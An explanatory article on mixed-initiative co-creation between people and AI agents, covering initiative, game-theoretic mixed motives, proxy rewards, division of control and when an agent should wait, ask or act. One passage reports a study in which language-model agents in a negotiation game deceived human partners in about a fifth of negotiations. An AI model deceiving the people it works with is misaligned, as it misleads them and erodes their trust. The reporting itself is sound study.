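# Mixed-initiative co-creation between people and AI agents with partly shared aims

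## What is mixed-initiative co-creation?

In mixed-initiative co-creation, a person and a computer each initiate contributions to a work, such as a song, a story or a game level. The subject belongs partly to human-computer interaction and partly to computational creativity, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs whose behaviour people would call creative. The computer's contributions usually come from an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Calling a system an agent implies nothing about whether it has feelings or welfare.

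Suppose a songwriter sings a verse while an agent accompanies her on piano. On the second pass, the agent replaces one of her major chords with a minor one. She didn't ask for the change, but she likes how unresolved the verse now sounds, so she keeps the chord and rewrites her last line to fit. Then she halves the tempo without warning. The agent thins out its part to match and later adds a countermelody, which she deletes. Taking the initiative means contributing something or changing direction without a request from the other side. The agent did this with the minor chord and the countermelody, and the songwriter did it when she changed the tempo.

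A songwriter who enters the chords and tempo and presses play is using the software as a tool. If she instead types "sad song about a ferry" and receives a finished recording, the system has created the song alone. Deterding, Hook and Fiebrink (2017), in *Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces*, place these arrangements at opposite ends of a spectrum. Mixed-initiative co-creation lies between them. The person and the computer each suggest, change and select material in response to the other, until an observer can no longer credit the creative decisions to one side alone.

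In *Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos describe two opposite kinds of game design tool and conclude that neither involves co-creation. In a level editor, the computer fills in gaps, finds paths and draws the picture, but the designer makes every creative choice. With a generator such as SpeedTree, which produces trees, the designer sets some parameters beforehand and can edit the result afterwards, but has no say while the program runs.

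### Where the terms come from

"Mixed initiative" began as a term for conversation. Carbonell used it in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues* (1970), for exchanges between a student and a teaching program. His program, SCHOLAR, examined students on the geography of South America. *On Mixed-Initiative Content Creation for Video Games* (Lai, Leymarie and Latham, 2022) describes its three modes. Only the computer asked questions in the testing mode, and only the student did in the question-and-answer mode. Carbonell kept the name "mixed initiative" for the third mode, in which either could ask or answer. Later writers, including Canaan, Menzel and colleagues in *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (2018), credit him with a looser definition, in which people and machines both contribute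 to solving a problem, "often without being asked explicitly". That definition applies more easily to drawing or level design, where hardly anyone asks questions.

In 1997, Novick and Sutton reviewed the uses of the word "initiative", found several, and broke initiative down into choice of task, choice of speaker and choice of outcome. Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Boosting Computational Creativity with Human Interaction in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creation Tasks*, explain these as who decides the topic, who decides when each party speaks, and who decides when the problem is solved. The songwriter decided to work on the verse, and she will decide when it is finished. Nobody assigned turns, because both of them played at once. The question of who had the initiative therefore has no single answer, even for ten minutes of work on one verse.

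Traum, in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, compared initiative to tempo in chess. Chess players always alternate turns, but a player has the tempo only when she can use her turn for her own plan instead of answering a threat. Traum argued that a speaker in a dialogue likewise has the initiative when she pursues her own objectives as well as responding. By that test, the agent's countermelody shows initiative, but its thinned-out piano part does not, because it only followed the music's new tempo.

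Davis (2013), in *Human-Computer Co-Creativity*, asked how programs could "collaborate as equals in the artistic creative process". His proposed system, CoCo Sketch, used rudimentary rules of abstract drawing and music theory to add lines and music while a person sketched. For Davis, co-creativity meant improvising in real time, with person and computer influencing each other's contributions. His insistence on equality is hard to defend, and Canaan and colleagues remark that a co-creative process can be useful even when the computer is far from an equal. Mutual influence has held up better as a criterion. Davis, Popova and colleagues (2014), in *Building Artistic Computer Colleagues with an Enactive Model of Creativity*, used it to distinguish co-creation from a division of labour, in which the result is only the sum of each party's contributions. One of their examples is Shimon, a percussion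 robot that analyses the rhythm and pitch of a human musician's playing and improvises along with it. The two fall into call and response, each building on what the other has just played.

Yannakakis and colleagues introduced the full phrase "mixed-initiative co-creation" in 2014, defining it as making artefacts "via the interaction of a human initiative and a computational initiative". Both the human and the computer must be proactive, though not necessarily equally, so spell-checkers and image editors don't qualify. The researchers reserved "co-creativity" for the stronger claim that the interaction fosters the participants' creativity, which their study examined only for the human designer.

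Their test case was Sentient Sketchbook, a program for designing strategy game maps. While the designer draws a rough map, a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and mutates candidates and keeps the fittest) produces variations on it and shows up to twelve at the edge of the screen. The designer doesn't request them, so the computer has some initiative. But the map changes only when the designer picks a suggestion to replace it. Liapis and Yannakakis also discuss Iconoscope, a classroom drawing game. They rate the computer's initiative lower there because it offers suggestions only after the player selects a computational assistant.

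Researchers still disagree about what counts as mixed-initiative co-creation. Some had counted the strategy game *Civilization IV* as a computer-led case, because the player enters a few settings and the program builds a world from them. Lai and colleagues reject this because the player never gets to respond, and because if such "fire and forget" programs qualified, so would every generator that takes an input. Running the program again doesn't count as responding, since it starts over with new random values. They require a loop in which every party remembers the state of the work and can contribute and respond at least once. But only one party has to be able to start the process, so an agent that never moves first could qualify.

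Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Design Space of Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity Systems*, avoid the difficulty by defining the two terms separately. A system is mixed-initiative if both the person and the AI can initiate changes, and co-creative if both can contribute content. An accompanist that volunteers criticism of the verse but never plays is mixed-initiative but not co-creative, while one that plays only on request is co-creative but not mixed-initiative. The most familiar way to use generative AI, typing a prompt and receiving a text or picture, occupies one corner of this design space, where the person always initiates and the AI always elaborates.

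Researchers still use the older vocabulary, although the technology has changed. *Incipit* (2026), on a tool for literary writing, builds on the accounts of 2014 and 2017; its model contributes candidates and structure, which the writer can accept, edit, replace or reject. But computers now do more unprompted. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes present systems as more agentic than the early ones and able to support more complex workflows, and *PaintCopilot* (2026) treats autonomy as extending over a whole sequence of painting actions. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reserves the word "co-creation" for work with an AI that has broad authority and also starts actions itself, and warns that involving such a partner dilutes the person's ownership of the work.

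### How an agent learns to contribute

Davis's CoCo Sketch followed stylistic rules that its designer had encoded, but many agents now learn how to act. A learning agent has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. For the accompanist, the observations might be the last few bars, the tempo, and which additions the songwriter kept. The actions are notes, chords and silences. A policy often gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random using those probabilities, so it may play the same verse differently twice. The agent learns by changing its policy, and it can do this using a dataset or feedback.

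To train the accompanist on a dataset, developers have it predict each note in a large collection of songs from the notes before it, and adjust its policy whenever the prediction is wrong. Language models learn to continue a text in much the same way. The trained accompanist plays whatever tends to come next in the collection. It may play very well, but the collection contains no information about what this songwriter wants tonight.

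Feedback can supply some of it through reinforcement learning. The agent plays something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards. For example, it might receive one point when the songwriter keeps an addition and minus one when she deletes it. Training usually aims to increase the total reward over a session, not just the next point, so a plain chord can be worth playing if it sets up a countermelody that she will keep.

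Such learning requires experiments, because an agent that has never tried a countermelody has no data on whether the songwriter likes them. Canaan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide her coins between the best machine so far and the ones she hasn't tried. Like the gambler's coins, the songwriter's patience limits how much the agent can experiment.

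Some systems use simpler arithmetic to learn from people's choices. In a spaceship-design program that Liapis and Yannakakis describe, the user sees eight ships and picks a favourite. The program scores ships on ten visual measures, such as symmetry and jaggedness, and after each pick it gives more weight to the features that the favourite has and the other ships lack. It then breeds new ships using the revised score. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) presents an agent that chooses its actions on a shared canvas based on the user's lines and their votes over time. Both programs have to infer what the person wants from their choices. In the spaceship program, those choices can visibly differ from what the user wants. Users often don't notice the differences in balance and shape that the program has learned from their picks, and the ships it breeds next surprise them.

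### Novelty and value

Researchers usually judge creative work by both its novelty and its value, which need to be measured separately. Canaan and colleagues adopt a definition of value as any measure of how desirable the result is. This measure may be specific to the field; for example, a game level needs to be playable, and a song might need to be singable. They measure novelty either as distance from a collection of earlier examples or as surprise, meaning how badly a model that has learned from those examples predicts the new one.

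The measures can give very different results. If the earlier points on a graph are (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9), a new point at (10,100) is very novel by distance, about 91 units from its nearest neighbour. But all five points lie on the curve y = x², so a model that has learned this pattern predicts the new point exactly, and by that measure the point isn't novel at all. Similarly, a listener who knows a style well may find a song predictable even if it sounds daring to everyone else.

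Neither measure should simply be maximized, as Canaan and colleagues show with a "poem generator" that prints long strings of random characters. Its output resembles no earlier poem, so the distance is large. Nobody can predict the next character better than chance, so the surprise is large too. The program would score higher on novelty than most poets, even though its output is hardly poetry. Several researchers therefore describe interest with a Wundt curve, which rises as novelty increases, reaches a peak and then falls. An agent would have to learn from a particular songwriter where her peak is, because the curve doesn't specify it.

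For shared sessions, Liapis and Yannakakis also propose a different standard of comparison, measuring an agent's novelty against what the user is currently making. They add a test of typicality, which checks whether the contribution still fits the user's idea of the kind of thing they are making. If it strays too far, the user may take it for a malfunction and discard it. Sentient Sketchbook sets a similar minimum standard by showing only playable maps, even when it evolves them to look different from the designer's own.

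An experiment with people suggests how much judging matters. In *Exploring Crowd Co-creation Scenarios for Sketches*, Parikh and Zitnick (2020) had people make digital sketches under several arrangements. The sketches were most creative, judged on novelty and value together, when participants took turns adding strokes and also voted on the best additions. When they collaborated without voting, novelty was high but quality was low. No machine took part, so the result applies to agents only by analogy, but it is consistent with what we would expect, given the poem generator, of any group that adds material and never selects.

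Novelty still has a use beyond the finished work. Canaan and colleagues cite experiments by Lehman and Stanley in which a search program looked only for behaviour unlike anything it had tried before, and used its objective only to decide when to stop. In environments where following the objective leads into dead ends, it beat programs that pursued the objective directly. A strange chord may be wrong for the song and still lead the songwriter to an idea she would not otherwise have had, so its value is hard to score when the agent plays it.

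### Control and purpose

Traum observed that initiative concerns "whose purposes are being concentrated on, and who is in 'control'". These are separate questions, and any account of a person and an agent working together must cover both.

Control here means the power to decide who acts, on what part of the work, and whose version stands. The songwriter shares this power with the agent, since she can delete anything but the agent decides when to interrupt her and with what. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) identifies two risks: a mistimed or overbearing contribution can derail the person, and too much deference can stall the work. Designers have devised various rules for when an agent should step in.

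The songwriter wants a good song, by a standard she may not be able to put into words. The agent's policy reflects whatever its training rewarded, perhaps the number of additions she keeps. Under that reward, the two aims often agree, since a chord she loves also earns the agent a point. They differ when an odd, risky idea might lead to a better chorus but earns nothing because she would probably delete it, or when a bland idea earns a point because she lets it through as harmless. Game theorists call a situation mixed-motive when the players gain from coordinating but rank the outcomes differently. The difference remains even though she can delete the agent's additions, because she can only choose among what its training led it to play and what she thinks of herself.

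## In what sense do the person and the agent both cooperate and compete?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A payoff is a number that shows how highly a player ranks an outcome. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) sort games by how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In a common-interest game, anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the others', though the payoffs need not be equal. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes, because the players' interests sometimes agree and sometimes conflict.

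The term "mixed-motive" comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling noticed that players who share every interest are "partners" and players who share none are "opponents", but that English has no good word for the two sides in a strike or a negotiation. His term describes the mix of mutual dependence and conflict in their relationship, not uncertainty on either side about what it wants.

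He illustrated the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. In the zero-sum version, Moriarty wins if they get off at the same station, and Holmes wins otherwise. In the common-interest version, both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. In the mixed-motive version, both again need to choose the same station, but Holmes gains more at one and Moriarty at the other.

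The songwriter and her accompanist can face the mixed-motive version, choosing harmonies instead of stations. Suppose they record a new verse in a single take. She sings either a melody that suits strange harmony or one that suits familiar harmony, and the agent plays strange or familiar chords without knowing which she has chosen. The table gives the songwriter's payoff first and the agent's second.

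| | Agent: strange | Agent: familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriter: strange | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Songwriter: familiar | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

She likes the strange verse best, but would rather have a coherent familiar one than a clash between melody and chords. The agent gets the highest reward for familiar harmony, perhaps because most users keep it. It gets no reward for a clash, since she will delete the take.

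Schelling proposed testing such cases by plotting every outcome on a graph, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a mixed-motive game, at least one pair of points lies on a rising line and at least one pair on a falling line. Here the line rises from the clash at (0,0) to either match, and falls from one match to the other. Game theorists have a musical version of the same table. In *Bach or Stravinsky?* (2006), an article for a Philharmonie Luxembourg festival brochure, two friends prefer different concerts, but each would rather hear the other's favourite composer together than their own alone.

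Mixed motives are common. Dafoe and colleagues consider every game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes. There are 144 such games, and in the vast majority the players have at least some interest in common. A person and an agent with identical or exactly opposite rankings would be more surprising.

### Splitting the payoffs in two

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a formula that separates cooperation from competition in a two-player game. If the players' payoffs for an outcome are u1 and u2, the common part is their average, (u1 + u2)/2, which both players receive. The opposed part is (u1 − u2)/2 for the first player and the negative of that for the second. The two parts add up to the original payoffs, and this is the only way to split a game into a common part and an opposed part. Kalai and Kalai's earlier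 paper, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), called the two quantities the "equal share" and the "payoff advantage".

| Outcome | Payoffs | Common half | Opposed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strange | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Both familiar | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| They differ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The common half is a game of pure teamwork that rewards the songwriter and the agent for matching, whichever match they reach. The opposed half is a zero-sum contest over which match they reach.

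If the contest were the whole game, the songwriter would always choose strange harmony, because it gives her 1 instead of 0 if the agent plays strange chords, and 0 instead of −1 if the agent plays familiar ones. By the same reasoning, the agent would always play familiar chords, so they would clash every time. In the contest a clash is only a draw, but in the full game both miss out on a verse that they each prefer to a clash.

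The common half can be largest when the players do different things. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and if they choose the same place they share its customers equally. When the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport, they earn $600 and $80. The formula splits this into $340 each, plus a $260 gain for the first vendor and an equal loss for the second. No other arrangement has such a large common half, but if each vendor considers only their own earnings, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. A songwriter who writes the words while an agent arranges the strings has a similar common interest with the agent in dividing the work.

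Kalai and Kalai's method requires payoffs that one player could transfer to the other, such as the vendors' dollars. The songwriter's satisfaction and the agent's reward have no common unit. If the developers multiplied all of the agent's rewards by ten, its ranking of the outcomes would stay the same. But the common half would become 6.5 for strange harmony and 15.5 for familiar harmony, and teamwork would seem to favour the familiar verse. We can therefore use the split to see that the pair have both a reason to match and a disagreement about how, but not to tell which is stronger. The game remains mixed-motive at any scale, because that depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes.

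### Why the agent's preferences differ

Developers don't usually intend an AI accompanist to disagree with songwriters about harmony. The disagreement can arise in four ways, which need different remedies.

The most familiar reason the agent's aims differ from the person's is an imperfect reward, such as the number of additions that users keep. Developers use a measurable substitute like this, called a proxy reward, because they cannot measure whether a verse is good.

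The person and the agent can also disagree when the reward is accurate for every user, because one model serves people with different tastes. Suppose nine users in ten prefer familiar chords, and the developers train a single policy on all their choices. Familiar chords will earn the most reward on average, so the agent will also play them for the tenth user, at least until it has observed enough of her choices to treat her differently. Information about the individual might solve this, but a better measure of musical quality wouldn't.

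The company that provides the agent also has interests. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes the principal-agent problem in economics as a potential mismatch of interests when one party makes decisions on behalf of another. The accompanist acts on the songwriter's behalf, but the company chose its training, which can work as the company intended and still conflict with the songwriter's interests. For example, a company that sells subscriptions might reward long sessions, and one that worries about copyright might penalize chords that resemble a famous song, even when the songwriter wants the allusion.

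Finally, designers may give an agent a different aim on purpose. Canaan and colleagues describe learning agents with two rewards, an external one for achieving a goal and an internal "curiosity" reward for learning something new. In their example, a space probe that mines ore predicts that one region is rich in ore and another is poor, then finds the opposite. Both discoveries may improve its model equally, but only the second yields ore. Similarly, an accompanist with a curiosity reward would gain from playing a chord when it could not predict the songwriter's response, whether or not she liked it. The agent might then favour strange harmony while the songwriter wants familiar harmony, which would swap the names in the table without changing the structure of the game.

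Canaan and colleagues also draw on Krüger and colleagues' distinction between adaptive tools and cooperative assistants, which differ in what happens when aims conflict. An adaptive tool adjusts to its surroundings but cannot resolve a mismatch between its goals and the user's. A cooperative assistant also has a model of the user and an interface through which the two can negotiate goals and responsibilities. Canaan and colleagues consider only the assistant mixed-initiative.

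### Games with a public goal and a secret one

Canaan and colleagues looked for existing games that pose the same problems as co-creation, so that co-creative agents could be tested in them. Collaborators often have to guess each other's plans from very little information, as do players of the card game *Hanabi*, who can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about the colours and numbers of each other's cards. In *Magic Maze*, the players share control of a group of pawns, but each player can move them in only one direction, much as collaborators with different skills share one work. *Minecraft* has no overall objective, so its players have to invent their own goals. In *Pandemic Legacy*, the goal of a mission can change halfway through.

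The researchers could not find a fully cooperative game in which one player hides goals from another. The games they list for this problem all involve rival factions or a possible traitor. One of them, *Dead of Winter* (2014), which they call semi-cooperative, also produces conflict among loyal players.

In *Dead of Winter*, all loyal players share a public objective, and each also has a secret one. A player wins only if the group achieves the public objective and she achieves her secret one. She therefore has good reason to help the group, but if she only helps, she may lose even when the group succeeds. For example, her secret objective may require her to hoard medicine that the others need. She then has to keep enough to meet that objective without keeping so much that the group fails. The others see her keeping medicine but cannot tell whether she is pursuing a harmless private aim or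 is the traitor that the rules sometimes assign.

The accompanist's reward for familiar chords depends on the songwriter keeping the verse, much as a secret objective depends on the public one. When the accompanist plays something odd, the songwriter likewise has several possible explanations: it may have misjudged the style, it may be exploring, or its reward may favour that kind of chord. Each calls for a different response, but she can't tell from the chord alone which is right.

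Language models have played a game of this general type against people. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player strategy game based on *Risk*, in which each player's secret objective is to conquer two of the map's four regions. Players can negotiate in private, promise not to attack each other, and place troops on another player's territory to support it. Nothing enforces their promises, and the first player to complete their objective wins. Forty people from one university played 82 games, with one person facing three language-model agents in each game. The researchers then ran agent-only games from the same starting positions.

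People were harder to bargain with than the agents. They closed deals in 73.5% of their negotiations, compared with 94.0% for the agents, and made about 0.06 promises of troops per deal, compared with 0.38. People also won more often, in 41.5% of games compared with 22.0% for the agents, although the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as people. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the agents kept 70.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did.

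This is a war game with a single winner, and nobody in it made anything creative. A song can please everyone who worked on it, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a songwriter and an accompanist would disagree. Still, when O'Neill and colleagues barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%, so cooperating helped even players who were ultimately rivals. The agents that agreed to nearly every deal also deceived their partners in about a fifth of negotiations, according to another model that read their private reasoning. An agent that readily accepts a person's proposal therefore may not share that person's aims.

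### Does the agent have any interests?

A sceptic could say that this takes the word "player" too literally. The accompanist has no stake in the verse, and nothing good or bad happens to it when she deletes a chord. If its policy favours familiar harmony when she wants strange harmony, the developers specified the wrong reward and should correct it. On this view, the mismatch is a fault in a tool rather than a conflict of interest.

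The objection has some support in how game theorists define their subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences. Someone who kicks a rock down a hill, it explains, needs to consider only the rock's weight, the slope and the likely effect on their foot, because the rock has no interests and doesn't help or resist. Kicking a person down the hill does call for game theory, because the person will try to anticipate the kick and the kicker has to think about how.

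Unlike the rock, the accompanist has a policy that chooses chords in response to what the songwriter does, and training has shaped those responses to increase a number. If she deletes countermelodies early in a session but keeps them when she is tired, a learning agent can start to play them late in the session. It would then make sense for her to plan for that, as she would with a stubborn pianist. The payoffs in the table describe what the policy pursues, judging by its choices across many situations, and they would be the same whether the cause were a human desire, a mistake in the code or a company's business plan. This is ordinary practice in game theory where, according to the Philharmonie Luxembourg article, a theorist assigns each player the objective that best captures its motivation and works out what follows, without questioning whether the objective is wise.

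The reply doesn't apply to a program that produces the same accompaniment whatever the songwriter does. An ordinary account of individual decision-making is enough there, because only her choices vary. The sceptic is also right that a payoff of 3 for the agent gives nobody a moral reason to prefer the familiar verse. The table can help us predict behaviour, but it can't show that the agent deserves a share of the result.

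"Specification error" is the right diagnosis when a reward failed to measure what the developers intended. It doesn't fit a deliberate taste for novelty, or the company that rewards long sessions, where the agent's policy serves the interests of people outside the collaboration. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a person and a fully aligned machine would have a purely common interest, but they regard this as an edge case among problems of cooperation. The sceptic's advice to correct the reward is sensible wherever it can be followed, but until someone does so, the songwriter has to work with the agent as it is.

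### What a pure teamwork model misses

We could instead model the pair as a team that shares one payoff, keeping only the common half of the table. Even a team can fail to coordinate, as in Schelling's example of two people dancing together to unfamiliar music, who want the same thing but may still step on each other's feet. Communication usually helps such teams, and so does an obvious convention. When Schelling asked people to name the same positive number as their partners without conferring, most chose 1. If the songwriter and the agent were only a team, any clash would come from one misreading the other, and a label reading "strange harmony, please" would be enough to prevent it.

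In the mixed-motive game, the person and the agent can clash even though each knows the other's payoffs exactly. Each may hold out for the match they prefer, expecting the other to give way. The label alone wouldn't help, because the agent could predict her preference perfectly and still favour familiar chords. She would have to change its reward or give it some reason to yield.

The two models also differ on whether the songwriter has reason to be honest. Schelling observed that secrecy helps players in pure conflict, while revealing information helps them in pure coordination. The songwriter would have no reason to mislead a teammate about her taste, but in the mixed-motive game she might delete a familiar chord that she finds acceptable, to push the policy towards stranger ones. A developer who assumed teamwork would treat the deletion as sincere, and the agent would overestimate her dislike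 of familiar harmony. Kalai and Kalai suggest a remedy for players who can make payments, since splitting the total equally gives both a reason to reveal what they know. It is hard to see how a songwriter would pay an agent, so designers would need another way to make honest feedback worthwhile.

Another difference concerns commitment, a move that a player cannot easily take back. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy knows they won't retreat. Giving up options can win concessions if reversing the decision would be impossible or would leave the player much worse off. If the two sides make incompatible commitments, both suffer. The songwriter could commit by recording a strange melody that she has no time to record again. If the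 agent can hear it before choosing, it earns 1 by playing strange chords and 0 by playing familiar ones.

The agent can gain the same advantage without planning to. If the developers fix its policy to always play familiar chords, the songwriter gets 1 by giving in and 0 by holding out. The agent gets its better match because it cannot adapt. Schelling warned that in games of mutual dependence "it is not always an advantage to possess initiative, knowledge, or freedom of choice". The person is usually the more flexible partner in a creative session, so this model gives a reason to expect that she will often be the one who compromises. A teamwork model gives no such reason, since a player cannot gain at a teammate's expense when both receive the same payoff.

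Dafoe and colleagues argue that researchers on alignment and human-machine interaction have paid relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which all become more important when the players meet repeatedly. Schelling thought that people often keep agreements because they would lose later opportunities to agree if they broke one, and that dividing a single dispute into consecutive parts can have the same effect. The songwriter and the agent could agree on a strange verse followed by a familiar chorus, with each free to stop cooperating if the other does. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar in their strategy game. When they told agents to keep negotiating with one partner, the share of agreements the agents followed through on rose from 70.6% to 77.0%, and the share of negotiations in which they deceived fell from 21.1% to 7.4%. Such an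 arrangement depends on memory, because an agent that retains nothing from the verse cannot return a favour in the chorus.

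## How can control be divided between person and agent?

A songwriter and her AI accompanist could divide control by section of the song, for example by agreeing to make the verse strange and the chorus familiar. They could also divide it by type of decision. She might let the agent choose its notes but have it play only when she nods. Or she might let it decide when to play, and choose afterwards what stays on the recording.

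*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers on co-creation and neighbouring fields such as human-robot interaction. It divides control into three powers: initiative, autonomy (the freedom to choose one's own creative actions) and authority (the power to make decisions and direct the work). The person or the AI can hold each power alone, or they can share it. The songwriter who nods keeps the initiative but gives up autonomy over the piano part. If she edits afterwards instead, she shares the initiative and keeps the authority.

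Autonomy and authority are easy to confuse. Issak and colleagues' example of full human autonomy is a drawing program that proposes ideas unprompted and lets the person accept, change or ignore them. But the program chooses those ideas, so by their own definition it has some autonomy, and the person has kept authority rather than full autonomy. An AI accompanist with autonomy but no authority determines which chords the songwriter hears, but can't put one on the record against her wishes.

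Two of the researchers classified six existing systems from their published descriptions.

| System | Activity | Autonomy | Initiative | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | Improvised theatre | Shared | Person | Person |
| LuminAI | Dance | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Snake Story | Story game | Shared | Shared | Person |
| ChatGPT | Writing | Shared | Person | Person |
| Reframer | Drawing | Person | Person | Person |
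| Shimon | Music | Shared | Shared | Shared |

The AI shares authority in only two of the six systems: LuminAI, which starts dancing by itself if its human partner waits too long, and Shimon, the percussion robot. Issak and colleagues point out that both improvise, so there is no finished work for anyone to have authority over. But Cyborg is also an improvised show that leaves nothing behind, and there a human curator picks which of the model's lines the performer speaks. It may matter more whether a person can reject the AI's output before the audience hears it. Cyborg's curator can do this, but nobody can take back a note that Shimon has played. If so, the songwriter has little authority over the accompanist while they play together and much more once she starts editing. Six systems are too few to settle this, and they were chosen partly because the researchers knew them.

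### Taking turns and dividing the task

*Modes for Creative Human-Computer Collaboration* (Kantosalo and Toivonen, 2016) distinguishes two ways a pair can organize its work. In alternating co-creativity, the partners take turns changing one piece until it satisfies both. In task-divided co-creativity, each partner does a different part of the creative process, and the result has to satisfy only one of them.

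They built on a model by Wiggins that treats creativity as a search. Each partner has a universe, U, of things it can process. Within U, one set of rules, R, determines which things are valid (songs, say, rather than strings of notes), and another, E, determines which are valuable. A third set, T, determines how the partner gets from one candidate to the next. If H is a move by the human and A is a move by the agent, taking turns changes a draft s into H(s), then A(H(s)), then H(A(H(s))), and so on. The pair seek a song that is valid and valuable by both partners' rules.

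There may be no such song. Kantosalo and Toivonen describe four ways in which one partner's move can leave the other stuck:

- The song may be outside the other's universe, as when the songwriter sings quarter tones to an agent that can represent only the notes of a piano.
- The agent may be able to process the song but not recognize it as valid, perhaps because its rules require four beats in a bar and she has written five.
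- It may recognize the song and place no value on it. They call this "artistic disagreement", and it is the closest of the four to the conflict over harmony.
- It may have no way of continuing from there.

Only a redesign can fix the first problem. For the others, the agent can skip its turn and wait for something it can use, or it can change its own rules. An agent that always changes its rules to suit her becomes more of a servant. Simply trusting her judgement is also risky, because if she is trusting the agent's judgement too, they may end up working on songs that neither likes.

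Dividing the task avoids most of this, because an agent can take part without a full set of rules. The roles are defining what counts as valid, generating candidates and evaluating them. In Evolver, a program that breeds artworks, the computer generates each population and the person picks which pictures will produce the next population. In STANDUP, a pun generator, the user chooses the type of joke and how familiar the words should be, and the computer does the rest. Whoever evaluates has most of the authority. In the systems Kantosalo and Toivonen examined, the person arguably always made at least the final judgement of when to stop.

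Taking turns doesn't guarantee equal control. In Tanagra, for example, a designer and a program take turns working on the same game level. The designer can overrule the program, but the program cannot move anything she has placed.

In *Customizing the Balance between User and System Agency in Human-AI Co-Creative Processes*, Moruzzi and Margarido proposed turning such arrangements into settings. Users would choose whether they and the AI share one task or divide it, whether they take turns or work in parallel, and how quickly the AI steps in. Users would also choose whether the AI may overwrite their work and who declares the piece finished, and they could require both sides to agree that it is. Because a long list of settings can itself be a burden, another setting controls how many the user sees.

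In their review, Issak and colleagues found two strategies for balancing control between the user and the AI. The user can configure the balance, or the AI can adjust its own share of control, for example by taking on more when the person seems overloaded. They observed that the right balance depends on the task, the context, and the user's preferences and expertise, but did not say how to choose it for a particular system.

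Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld returned to the practical problem in 2026 with a deck of 20 role-play cards, described in *Gamification of Control in Co-Creativity through Design Cards*. Thirteen of the cards each cover one aspect of control from an enlarged framework, which adds to the original three powers four aspects of the continuing relationship, such as friction and adaptability, and six of the wider circumstances, such as trust and the stage of the work. Players act out a card in a given scene, perhaps as a chef or a fashion designer, while the other teams guess which card it is. Two cards are blank so that players can add their own ideas, because the framework drew on people who design co-creative systems and left out artists. The deck offers a way to teach people about the balance of control, but the researchers planned workshops and reported no trial, so there is no evidence yet from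 this work about which balance works.

### When to wait, ask or act

The best-known rule for adjusting a system's own initiative predates these frameworks. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and could offer to put a meeting in the calendar. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking, whichever had the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

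Suppose the songwriter has stopped playing halfway through a line, and the accompanist estimates a probability p that she wants it to suggest the next chord. The outcomes might have these values for her:

| | Help wanted | Help not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 |

Asking is never the best thing to have done, since a question delays help that she wants and interrupts her if she doesn't want any. But it is never terrible. The expected utilities are:

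- Act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p
- Wait: 0.2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 1/3. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 7/9. The agent should wait if p is below 1/3, ask if it is between 1/3 and 7/9, and play the chord if it is above 7/9. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.75, waiting 0.6 and acting 0.5. If the agent could not ask, it should switch from waiting to acting at p = 5/9, where each is worth only about 0.56.

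The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry. If the songwriter is in the middle of a take, the value of an unwanted question might be 0.4 instead of 0.7. The agent should then ask only if p is between 1/2 and 2/3. If the value fell below 0.25, asking would never be the best choice, whatever p was.

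LookOut could also limit the damage from a wrong guess. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the user to do the rest. An accompanist that was unsure of the harmony could similarly play a single bass note. LookOut's users could set the values or thresholds themselves, so they kept some authority over its initiative.

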